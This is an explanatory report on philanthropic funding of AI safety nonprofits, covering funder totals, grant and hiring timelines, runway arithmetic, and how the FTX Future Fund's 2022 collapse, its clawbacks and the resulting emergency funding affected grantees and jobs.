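# Philanthropic funding cycles and hiring at AI safety nonprofits

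## How AI safety nonprofits are paid for and how a grant becomes a job

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Part of this work happens inside AI companies, universities and governments. Much of the rest happens at nonprofits, most of them young and small, that rely on grants from a few wealthy donors. The number of people these nonprofits can employ therefore depends on how much those donors give, which changes a lot from year to year. A funder may double its giving in twelve months, or it may collapse, as the FTX Future Fund did in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Either event changes the number of jobs available, usually after a delay.

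The nonprofits do different kinds of work. Redwood Research and FAR.AI employ researchers who run experiments on AI models. METR (pronounced "meter") tests the most capable AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. GovAI works on policy. Kairos and BlueDot Impact train newcomers and help them enter the field. Epoch AI gathers public data on how fast AI is advancing.

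Almost no AI safety nonprofit has much to sell. METR, for example, took in $13.6 million in 2024. Contributions made up 99.7 percent of that, according to tax filing data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, and investment income made up the rest. METR publishes its findings for free, and it earned nothing that year from fees for services. Its richest potential customers are AI companies, but it assesses those companies and has accepted no funding from them. It does use a large amount of free access to their models, which saves money but doesn't pay salaries. It now gets a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

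Epoch AI has gone further in finding paying clients. Its *Funders* page lists engagements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British science ministry and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, but it still relies primarily on donors. Contract work can support a few staff, but nobody has yet shown that it can fund a whole organization in this field.

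### Who gives the money

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. Most of its money still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give away their fortune. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) stressed its goal of helping more funders increase their impact. It also wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures as it took on other donors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder).

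Manifund, a small online grant platform, maintains the fullest public comparison of funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table lists every funder in the November 1, 2026 edition with an expected total of at least $20 million for the year.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | The funder's own forecast |
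| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (estimate) | Public statements; no list of grants yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M (target) | A hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M (upper limit) | "Up to" $100M, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M (plan) | A job posting from August 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations published in September 2026 |
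| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M (forecast) | First round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M (estimate) | Private communications with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | No totals published for its 2026 calls |

Longview advises rich donors and directs most of its money by recommending grants to them. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also gives to animal welfare. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began as a way to distribute donations from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, runs grant rounds shared by several donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

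Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 column. There are fewer independent donors than rows because the same people fund several of them, so adding up the columns would count some dollars twice. According to Manifund, Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the roughly $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Moskovitz and Tallinn both put money into Lightcone Commons.

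The 2026 figures are also much less certain than the 2025 ones, and the OpenAI Foundation's entry is the clearest example. In June 2026 the Foundation said that more than $130 million of grants in AI resilience, its name for work on protecting society from AI risks, were close to final. By November it had not published a list of recipients, and AI safety groups have no way to apply. A nonprofit director could not responsibly include any of that $250 million in a hiring plan.

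In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put the funder's 2025 commitments at $351 million, which is $58 million less than the figure in the table, mainly because the two figures differ in scope. Manifund added the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI.) Coefficient Giving's own figure covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the field and supporting them there.

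But scope can't be the full explanation, because $351 million is also more than the entire total on the first fund's list. Some of the money must be in the second fund or missing from the public lists, and Manifund found large grants that Coefficient Giving had announced but not listed. The lists also change after publication. The second fund's total for 2025 dropped from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because Coefficient Giving re-dated or reclassified some grants. The $409 million figure is good enough for comparing funders, but the $351 million figure is better for comparing years because Coefficient Giving has published a 2024 figure on the same basis.

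### From first conversation to first day at work

Epoch AI's latest grant was a renewal, and both Epoch AI and its funder, Coefficient Giving, have published the amounts. Two Coefficient Giving staff members, Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser, recommended $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving described the grant as a case in which its staff had encouraged a grantee to propose a bigger plan. Epoch AI is using the money to roughly triple its capacity.

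A new grant usually starts when someone at the funder takes an interest. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual stages. A staff member called the grant investigator talks to the group and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator looks at what the group wants to do, what it would cost, and how the group would use a larger or smaller sum. This investigation normally takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for complex and multi-year grants. Groups that apply through an open call can skip the opening stage, and so can many groups seeking a renewal of similar size.

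Senior staff then decide, often within one or two weeks. Their approval is conditional because the company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. It recommends them to a funder such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose assets can no longer return to the donor. The funder does its own legal checks before paying. In 2024, the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits and 40 for those elsewhere. For universities, it was 50 days in the US and 76 abroad.

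These figures add up to about two to four months for an ordinary grant to a US nonprofit, from the start of the investigation to the arrival of the money, and about five and a half to eight months for a complex grant to a nonprofit abroad. Coefficient Giving has been cutting these times, and in one recent case it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. That grant went to a Fields medalist, and the funder wanted to move quickly, so most applicants probably can't expect the same speed.

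Epoch AI's payment of $22.7 million arrived in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the $68 million, which suggests that the funder is paying in yearly installments. The other two-thirds is a commitment, meaning money that a funder has promised to a named recipient but not yet paid. Press coverage and job advertisements nearly always quote the full sum, although the bank balance reflects only what has been paid.

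Once the money has arrived or is nearly certain, the director divides it into budget lines. Much of each grant dollar goes to things other than salary, such as benefits, payroll taxes, offices and computing. Pay made up about half of METR's spending in 2024, going by ProPublica data, and about 40 percent of Redwood Research's in 2022, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Directors therefore plan with an "all-in" cost per person, which can be around twice the advertised salary.

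Hiring adds at least a couple of months. GovAI's *Hiring Specialist* advertisement lists a written application, a paid work test, and then an interview with reference checks, a common sequence in the field. A quicker example comes from Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that helps people found AI safety organizations. Its advertisement, *Catalyze is hiring*, closed on October 5, 2025 and gave early November as the ideal start. If the investigation for an ordinary US grant opens on January 1, the job is advertised for a month once the money arrives, and the new employee starts a month after the advertisement closes, the first new salary falls between early May and early July.

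A group can shorten this process by advertising the job before the money arrives. The risk is low with Coefficient Giving, which reports that it has paid more than 99.5 percent of the grants it conditionally approved. However, each grant has an effective date, by default the day the last party signs, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* does not allow the grant to cover earlier expenses. A group has to use other money to pay a new employee who starts before that date, so groups without savings have to delay the start.

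Most of the unpredictable delay comes before approval, when the applicant can do nothing about it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30, more than five months later. The head of the company that runs the process acknowledged delays in grant decisions. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety research in May with decisions due over the summer, and as of November 1 Manifund could find no announced winners. (Silence in public doesn't prove silence in private. Lightcone Commons had published no results by that date either, yet at least one recipient already knew its amount.)

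Funders decide on small grants much faster. BlueDot Impact, which began giving grants at scale in 2026, takes five days on average to decide on sums of up to $20,000. A grant of that size can pay for a short project or an event, but it is not enough to support a permanent position.

### How long the money lasts and what it can pay for

Two grants of the same size can support very different amounts of hiring, depending mainly on how long they last. From 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI received one large payment from Open Philanthropy each April: $6.9 million, $4.1 million, and $8.5 million. Whatever the funder may have said in private, an organization funded this way learns each spring how large it can be for the next twelve months. Epoch's new grant covers three years, and Redwood Research has more than $70 million for two years.

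One-year grants make hiring awkward because the renewal process starts so soon. Coefficient Giving's farm animal team, which has published more about renewals than the funder's AI teams have, aims to open the review at least three months before a grant ends. On that timetable, a group on one-year grants would spend the last quarter of every year not knowing whether its funding would continue, and anyone it hired in those months would depend on a renewal that had not yet been approved. The farm animal team's own grants are typically longer; *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* gives two years as the standard length.

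The same team often gives a departing grantee one more year of funding at the old rate, though it doesn't guarantee this. An exit grant lets the group keep its staff while it looks for another funder, but hiring more people during that year would be unwise. One-off project grants usually end without renewal. It is unclear whether the AI teams follow the same practices, and those of a team that works on farm animals are only a rough guide.

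An unrestricted grant, which funders call general support, can pay for anything within the organization's charitable purpose, while a restricted grant pays for one named thing. Alongside its general support, Epoch AI received $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers and $600,000 in July for computing. The tracker grant can pay the people who build the tracker but not an economist working on something else, and any money left over would not be available for other salaries.

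Coefficient Giving requires grantees to return unused restricted money when the project or grant period ends, unless it agrees to an extension. It also typically limits indirect costs, meaning overhead not tied to a single project, to 15 percent of direct costs for organizations other than universities. A nonprofit funded entirely by restricted grants can therefore have enough money to hire researchers but too little for the staff who run payroll and recruitment.

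General support over several years produces bursts of job advertisements. Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years and opened hiring for ten roles in the post announcing the grant. It had already doubled in size over the previous six months and planned to double again in the next six. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million of commitments during 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. Some of the money that funders promised in early 2025 would therefore not fund a filled job until late 2026. Part of it would never fund staff jobs, since FAR.AI also planned fellowships for 20 or more people a year and a third annual workshop.

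METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising constrains METR's recruiting "to some degree", especially given what AI companies now pay. The qualifier is fair, since a group needs more than money before it can hire.

### Runway

A grant affects hiring decisions through runway, which is how long an organization can keep paying its costs from the money it has. Runway in months is that money divided by the yearly cost, multiplied by twelve.

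Financial reserves vary widely among AI safety nonprofits. At the end of 2024, METR had net assets of $5.4 million and had spent $8.2 million that year, so its net assets equaled about eight months of spending. Redwood Research had $6.5 million and had spent $2.9 million, or about 27 months' worth. Net assets only approximate cash, and both organizations have raised a great deal since then. By comparison, more than half of the 2,206 US nonprofits in a Nonprofit Finance Fund survey had three months of cash or less, and 18 percent had a month or less, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Colliding Crises Are Straining Nonprofit Finances, Survey Finds*.

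Redwood's accounts also show why a nonprofit that depends on grants needs savings. Its revenue was $13.9 million in 2021, $12.0 million in 2022, $10.0 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It still spent $2.9 million in 2024, largely out of money it had received earlier. Nonprofits receive grants in occasional large sums but pay salaries every month, so a year's revenue is a poor guide to whether they are hiring.

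A hypothetical group has 20 staff, each costing $200,000 a year all-in, for a total of $4 million a year. It has $4 million in the bank, and a funder has committed another $3 million. It plans to hire five more people at the same cost, which would raise its spending to $5 million a year. To keep the example simple, all five start at once and no other money comes in.

| | Commitment is paid | Commitment fails |
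|---|---|---|
| Five hires made | 16.8 months | 9.6 months |
| No hires made | 21 months | 12 months |

If the commitment is paid and the group hires as planned, it has $7 million to spend at $5 million a year. That gives it 16.8 months of runway, which is comfortable enough to expand. If the commitment fails after the new people have started, runway drops to 9.6 months. If it fails before they start and the director cancels the openings, the group has 12 months.

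The difference of 2.4 months matters because eight months can pass between the start of an investigation and payment when the funder is slow and the grant is complicated. A group with 9.6 months left would then have about seven weeks to find a replacement funder and get an investigation started. A group with 12 months left would have about four months, enough time to be refused by one funder and try another.

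A cautious director can also delay the hires. If the five people start six months from now instead of today, and the commitment then fails, the money lasts 10.8 months instead of 9.6. More usefully, the director may learn about the failure during those six months, before anyone has signed a contract. Restrictions on grants reduce how long the money lasts. If $1 million of the bank balance is a restricted grant for a project that none of these people work on, only $3 million is available for their salaries. Without the commitment, that lasts 7.2 months with the hires and nine months without them.

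When funding falls short, AI safety nonprofits usually cancel openings before they dismiss staff. Cancelling an unfilled position costs nothing, nobody loses a job, and the group keeps everyone who knows how the work is done. If the money arrives later, the director can repost the job within a day. Dismissing five people saves the same $1 million a year as cancelling five openings, minus severance, but rebuilding the team may take a year or more. So the usual first response to bad news from a funder is a hiring freeze, in which the group opens no new positions but keeps its current staff. The choice is harder if an offer has already gone out, because the candidate may have resigned from another job to accept it.

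In the example, though, a freeze only brings the group back to 12 months of funding, well short of the 16.8 it had been counting on. To make the $4 million last 16.8 months, the group would have to cut its costs to about $2.9 million a year, enough for 14 people. It would have to cancel all five openings and dismiss six of its 20 staff.

Survey data on all US nonprofits fit this order of events. At the end of 2024, 52 percent planned to hire in the coming year, according to Urban Institute figures reported by The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Within the first four to six months of 2025, during cuts and delays in government funding, that share fell to 38 percent. The share planning layoffs rose only from 3 to 7 percent, though it reached 15 percent among groups whose own funding had been disrupted. One such group, quoted by The Seattle Medium, had frozen hiring for most of a quarter because of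 late payments. Another was trying to hold off layoffs and did not know how much longer it could.

Most of these groups do not work on AI safety, and many of them depended on government money, which few AI safety nonprofits do. The figures also record plans, which did not always hold. By late 2025, data from the job board Idealist pointed to layoffs as the cause of much of the sector's contraction. The sequence still seems likely to carry over to AI safety nonprofits, since it follows from how long a group's money will last and has little to do with its cause. It also makes a funding cut hard to see from outside while it is happening. People notice layoffs, but not a position that a director removed from next year's budget before it was advertised, so a count of layoffs will miss much of the hiring that a lost grant has stopped.

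## Promised money and paid money: the FTX Future Fund collapse

The FTX Future Fund, a large funder that gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses, stopped paying when those businesses went bankrupt in November 2022. Its outstanding commitments all failed in the same week. The effect on nonprofits differed greatly depending on whether they were hoping for a grant, had an approved grant that hadn't been paid, or had already received and spent the money.

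A funder's money can be pledged, committed, paid, or paid but recoverable. A pledge is a donor's stated intention to give. Unlike a commitment, it usually has no named recipient. Recoverable money is already in the grantee's account, but a court can order the grantee to give it to the donor's creditors (a clawback).

In ordinary years, a director can hire against a commitment almost as safely as against cash, because a funder like Coefficient Giving pays nearly every grant it approves. But that record comes from years when the funder had money. One funder's commitments tend to be paid or missed together, so even a near-perfect payment record is weak evidence about how likely the funder is to fail.

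### What the fund promised and what it paid

The FTX Future Fund launched in late February 2022 with plans to distribute at least $100 million that year and, in principle, as much as $1 billion. No nonprofit could budget for a share of that $1 billion. The fund took applications for three weeks, received more than 1,700, and funded 69 of them with a total of $27 million. About 96 percent of applications received nothing, and the average across all applications was about $16,000.

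The fund also recruited more than 100 "regrantors", who had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and could propose grants to anyone. Fund staff usually approved these proposals within 72 hours. The staff also chose some grants themselves, most of them large. By the end of June the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| How the fund found the grant | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
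|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Fund staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

The fund rounded its figures, so the columns don't add up exactly. AI made up about 15 percent of the money. Staff chose only one AI grant, probably the $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit trying to use AI to improve human reasoning. *FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite* lists that grant among FTX's larger gifts. Another $34 million went to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many AI safety researchers and donors have come from that movement, and some of the money probably helped AI safety groups too.

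The June figures are probably too low for November. Fortune (2022) put the fund's awards at $160 million as of September 1. If AI's share was the same as in June, about $24 million of that would have been for AI. The true figure may be higher, since the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, received $6.5 million alone, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). That is a third of the June total for AI, though part of it may have come after June or through another FTX entity.

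The fund's team resigned on November 10, though Reuters dates the announcement to November 11, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. They didn't say how much was still unpaid.

Outsiders estimated the unpaid amount by subtraction. According to one press report, $90 million had passed through the Future Fund, which would leave about $70 million of the $160 million unpaid. Someone who believed the regrants came on top of the $160 million guessed that $90 million was unpaid. Both estimates could be badly wrong, because the press figure may have been an older count of awards rather than payments. If $70 million to $90 million really was unpaid, and AI's share of it was the same as in June, AI projects lost roughly $11 million to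 $14 million in promised money. That is a rough guess, and the fund has published no figure that settles the question.

So much could be outstanding partly because funders often pay large grants in installments. ProPublica had a grant from Building a Stronger Future, a separate Bankman-Fried foundation, with payments still due in April 2023 and April 2024. Fortune reported that the foundation put both on hold. Leaders at ProPublica, a large newsroom with many donors, told staff that they would use other resources to continue the work. New AI safety groups that had built their budgets around one funder often couldn't do the same.

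### What happened to jobs

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works on AI among other causes, said the collapse led it to pause plans to open some research roles in longtermism, which is concerned with protecting humanity's distant future. It had planned to open them the next month and still expected to do so later in 2023. It made no layoffs and cut no salaries. When asked, it couldn't say which other organizations were freezing positions.

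People who depended on a grant for their living costs had less protection. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes a student who began a four-year doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on $158,000 the Future Fund had awarded for fees and living costs. The money hadn't come by November, but the student expected it before the first end-of-term bill. After the collapse, the student's college gave the student until January 31 to find other funding. The student found none, put the doctorate on hold and left on February 1.

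Lightcone Infrastructure is the best-documented case among organizations close to AI safety. It runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where researchers publish and discuss much of the field's work. It had received around $4 million in FTX grants and had spent almost all of it when FTX failed. It had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter of that year. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, its fundraising appeal from the end of November 2024, describes how its spending fell from $8 million a year to $3 million.

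Lightcone's core team had grown by about one person a year, to seven at the time of the appeal, so the fall in spending does not mean that it dismissed more than half its staff. A good part of the earlier spending probably went to renovating a conference campus in Berkeley. Lightcone also lost funders other than FTX. The appeal names a handful of donors who kept it going through 2023, including the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each.

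Beyond cases like these, there is little public evidence about jobs. It is hard to find an AI safety nonprofit that named the collapse as its reason for dismissing staff or withdrawing a job offer. People at the time expected many hiring freezes, but they mostly speculated about organizations in general. Some offers may well have fallen through without becoming public, because candidates who lost them had little reason to publicize it and directors facing budget shortfalls had even less.

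How the fund gave its money also helps explain the silence about layoffs. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants in the June figures, and about two-thirds of all regrants were below $50,000. A grant of that size might pay one person for a few months of research or study. When it fell through, that person lost income, but no employer had a layoff to announce. Most of the money was in larger grants, with 41 grants of at least $500,000 making up $109 million of the $132 million. So the damage to staff jobs was probably concentrated in a few dozen organizations, while a much larger number of people lost stipends and small projects.

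### Money that grantees had but could not safely spend

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate (the legal body that gathers its remaining assets for creditors) can demand that some recipients of past payments give them back. Howcroft described the rule for payments within 90 days of the bankruptcy filing. A second rule, on fraudulent transfers, reaches back two years. It covers payments that a company made to cheat its creditors, or made while insolvent without getting reasonable value in return. Grants are exposed under this rule because the donor gets nothing back that creditors could use. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX failed, so all its payments were recent enough for the estate to pursue.

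A 1998 US law gives charities some protection, but it covers gifts from individuals, not companies, and doesn't apply if the donor meant to defraud creditors. Having spent the money on exactly the charitable work it promised isn't a reliable defense for a grantee either. This makes some sense from the creditors' point of view, since FTX's customers lost their savings and got nothing from the grant, while the charity got its project. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks the law is too harsh on nonprofits and has noted that some judges have called for changes to it.

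For months, nobody could tell grantees how far the estate would go to recover their grants. FTX wouldn't say whether its foundation was part of the bankruptcy. On February 5, 2023, it asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month and warned that it might sue those who refused. The request did not mention the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Reuters that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait and see.

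Even a modest risk of clawback can stop a group from hiring. Suppose a group has $400,000 of FTX money, enough to employ two people for a year at a total cost of $200,000 each, and its director thinks there is a one in four chance that the group will have to repay everything. Setting aside the expected loss of $100,000 would not protect the group, because the estate would ask for either the full $400,000 or nothing. If it asked after the group had spent the money on a year of salaries, the group could not repay it. Unless the group has other savings, the director has to choose between leaving the whole sum in the bank and risking the organization's survival.

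Some grantees apparently did leave the money in the bank. Open Philanthropy's emergency program accepted applications from groups that had received FTX money and wanted to set it aside for creditors. When asked about organizations that didn't want to pay employees from funds a court might take back, a staff member encouraged them to apply too. Howcroft spoke to a US grantee who was trying to return more than $150,000. Some of this reluctance was moral rather than legal, since many grantees did not want to keep money that might have come from fraud. One person with a small grant later reported waiting until the deadline for lawsuits had passed and then donating all of it to charities that help the world's poorest people. The money had probably gone unused for the two years before that.

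Clawback risk can also drive away new donors, who don't want their gifts to end up with FTX's creditors. In late 2023, people asked whether ordinary donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to AI safety researchers, might go toward a settlement. The answer was no, but anyone who was unsure had a good reason to give elsewhere that year.

### What grantees repaid

The FTX estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. FTX companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The estate's lawyers started with the largest and worked down, and they decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. These findings come from a court-appointed examiner's 2024 review of the estate's work, quoted in *FTX Examiner Report* by Molly, a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team who posts under a first name.

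In hindsight, someone with a very small grant could have spent it with little danger, but they had no way to know this in early 2023. The examiner gave no dollar figure for "smallest", and Molly knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the US and UK that housed effective altruism projects such as the career advice group 80,000 Hours, made the largest known repayment. Its *EV updates*, from December 2023, gives the total as $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If the examiner's count includes this sum, it is more than a third of the $70 million.

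The larger figure, about $26.8 million, covers both the UK and US charities. It is therefore compatible with a statement quoted in *habryka's quick takes* that the UK charity had returned only $4,246,503, although Habryka noticed an apparent contradiction. The difference, $22.54 million, matches the roughly $22.5 million in the court filing for the US charity. Most of the US money had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, with about $750,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund.

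The settlement took 13 months to reach. In the meantime, Effective Ventures hired more in-house legal staff because of the collapse and checked its donors more strictly.

Other organizations got different terms. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities and doesn't work on AI safety, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and passed it on six months before the bankruptcy. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, minus legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, which protected the charities it had given the money to.

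The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on catastrophic risks, returned all of its FTX funds. It is less clear whether the Center for AI Safety returned any. In October 2023 FTX's new managers went to court for information about the $6.5 million, but this was an early step and doesn't show that the nonprofit had to repay anything.

Lightcone had the hardest time because it had already spent the money. It offered the estate around $700,000 to $900,000, a large part of its remaining assets, and the estate refused without making a counteroffer. Habryka spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and nearly all of them advised against replying to the estate's letters in the meantime. Habryka has since called that advice a mistake. The estate then sued over transfers that began in March 2022, eight months before the bankruptcy and well outside the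 90-day window that had worried grantees at first.

By the end of November 2024 the two sides had settled, with the help of $1.7 million from Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corp. Much of this was an advance on future donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of any amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million. Lightcone therefore had to use part of its future income to pay a second time for work it had finished in 2022. Until Lightcone had repaid the advance, a new recommendation from the fund would have overstated by a factor of two how many people the money could employ.

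The estate had two years to file clawback suits, and the deadline passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension. As Molly explained in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees should be safe in US courts if the estate hadn't sued them by then and they hadn't agreed to give it more time. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the period there is six years, though the estate seems unlikely to hire lawyers in another country to recover a small grant. For most grantees, the FTX money they received in 2022 remained at risk of clawback until late 2024.

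### Emergency funding

Open Philanthropy soon opened an application form for the Future Fund's grantees. To save time, it asked them to attach the materials they had already sent to the Future Fund instead of writing new ones. Groups could apply if they had lost promised money or wanted to set aside money they had received, even if they had plenty of savings. Open Philanthropy planned to answer urgent requests by the applicant's deadline where it could, and most others within six weeks. That was fast enough to prevent layoffs at a group with a few months of runway.

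But the program covered only AI risk, biosecurity, and building the longtermist community. Based on the June figures, roughly $84 million of the Future Fund's $132 million had gone to these areas. More than a third of the money had supported other things, such as economic growth, space governance, or grants to "exceptional people". Those grantees mostly had to look elsewhere for funding, which left them worse off than AI safety groups.

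Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace the money that Future Fund grantees had lost. It was raising its funding standard at the same time and judged applications against that standard, with some extra weight for stability and continuity. It warned that it might turn down a sizable fraction of them, so it could reject a project that the Future Fund had approved even if nothing about the project had changed. It is unclear how much money the program eventually gave out.

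Some grantees asked Open Philanthropy to promise to cover any clawbacks, rather than give them new grants, so that they could start spending the money they already had. Supporters argued that most clawbacks would never happen, so the promise would cost little while freeing a lot of money at once and sparing people a great deal of worry. One commenter objected that insurance can attract lawsuits, because a lawyer with little reason to sue a graduate student who has spent the grant has much more reason if a billionaire's foundation will pay.

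Open Philanthropy decided not to offer such a guarantee. The estate later left the smallest grants alone, which suggests that guaranteeing those would have been cheap. But it left them alone because they weren't worth the legal costs, and it might have pursued them if a rich guarantor had backed them. The estate recovered $26.8 million from Effective Ventures, so guaranteeing large grants could have been very expensive. A guarantee limited to grants below, say, $50,000 would probably have been a reasonable compromise, since it would have helped the people least able to pay for a lawyer.

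Open Philanthropy also declined Lightcone's 2023 request for money to return to FTX's creditors. This is understandable for a funder, because such a grant pays for work already done. But it meant that emergency funding protected future projects better than past ones, and a group that had spent its FTX grant quickly, as funders usually want, was worse off than one that had spent it slowly.

### The fall in small donors

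The collapse had a slower effect on people who give much smaller amounts. Many of them donate through EA Funds, a platform that hosts the Long-Term Future Fund and funds for global health, animal welfare and effective altruism. From its founding in 2017 until December 2022, the first full month after FTX failed, EA Funds had more donors each month than in the same month a year earlier. By the start of 2023 the number of donors was about 10 percent lower than a year before, and by September about 20 percent lower.

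December is normally the best month of the year for charities. In the five years before the collapse, EA Funds had on average 36 percent more donors in December than in November. In December 2022 the rise was only 6 percent.

The amount donated also fell, but this is weaker evidence that FTX's collapse reduced giving. In the first nine months of 2023, donations through EA Funds were 23 percent below the same months of 2022 and 57 percent below those of 2021, so they had already dropped by about 44 percent between 2021 and 2022, before FTX collapsed. Cryptocurrency and technology shares had lost much of their value in 2022, and 2021 had been an unusually good year for the platform. A few large gifts can also change the totals a lot. The number of donors is a better measure because it kept growing through the bad markets of 2022 and fell only after the bankruptcy.

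These donors matter less for hiring than a large funder does, at least in dollars. The Long-Term Future Fund raised about $1.3 million through EA Funds from January to August 2023, then $875,000 in September. If donations on that scale fell by a quarter, the field would lose the money for a few salaries, whereas the Future Fund had awarded $20 million for AI in its first four months. But the loss would mostly affect people at the start of their careers, because the Long-Term Future Fund pays for things like a few months of study before a first job in AI safety.

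Distrust may also have lasted longer than the shortage of cash. A survey of the effective altruism community in December 2022 found that 30 percent of respondents had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. New pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate a share of their income, were about 70 percent lower in 2023 than in 2022. January was especially weak, possibly because there was no pledge drive that year, but the later months were low too. Most of the people who would otherwise have pledged would have given for many years, so AI safety groups would have received the lost money gradually, long after the legal proceedings over FTX had ended.

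## The funding bar: how a funder decides which jobs exist

Open Philanthropy was raising its funding bar when the FTX Future Fund's former grantees applied to it for help. A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. When a funder raises its bar, a group can lose its grant even if the funder gives away as much money that year as before.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to give and receives $100 million of proposals it considers worth funding, so it funds them all. Then another funder fails, and the groups it supported apply to the first funder, raising the total to $160 million. The first funder still spends $100 million, which now covers only 62.5 percent of the proposals by value. It ranks them and funds from the top down until the money runs out, and the last proposal funded sets the new bar.

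If each job costs $200,000 a year and the grants pay for nothing else, the two funders together supported 800 jobs, and the surviving funder supports 500. The 300 lost jobs are all at the weakest-ranked projects, but many of those projects never took money from the funder that failed. If the new proposals are about as strong as the old ones, the surviving funder will reject 37.5 percent of each group. It will then drop $37.5 million of work that it used to fund, eliminating about 188 jobs at organizations whose work is as good as it was the year before.

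A higher bar can also stop hiring at a group that keeps its grant. Extra money usually does less good than the first money a project receives, so a funder may rank the first $1 million of a grant far above the second. If only the first $1 million clears the bar, the group can keep its current staff but may have to cancel the openings that the second would have paid for.

### Open Philanthropy's pause

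In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the three areas it called longtermist: AI risk, biosecurity, and the growth of the effective altruism community. It gave three reasons. Many more groups would be asking it for grants now that FTX money was gone. Its own capital had shrunk over the year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. The field was also growing, and Open Philanthropy's spending was growing with it.

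Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, according to its chief executive, Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. By March 2024 they had recovered to about 25 percent below their level at the end of 2021. Much of this change came from Meta shares, though Open Philanthropy had warned in 2022 that some people overestimated how much of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth was in Meta. Press estimates of that wealth also left out money already in foundations. Meta's share price was therefore only a rough guide to what Open Philanthropy could spend.

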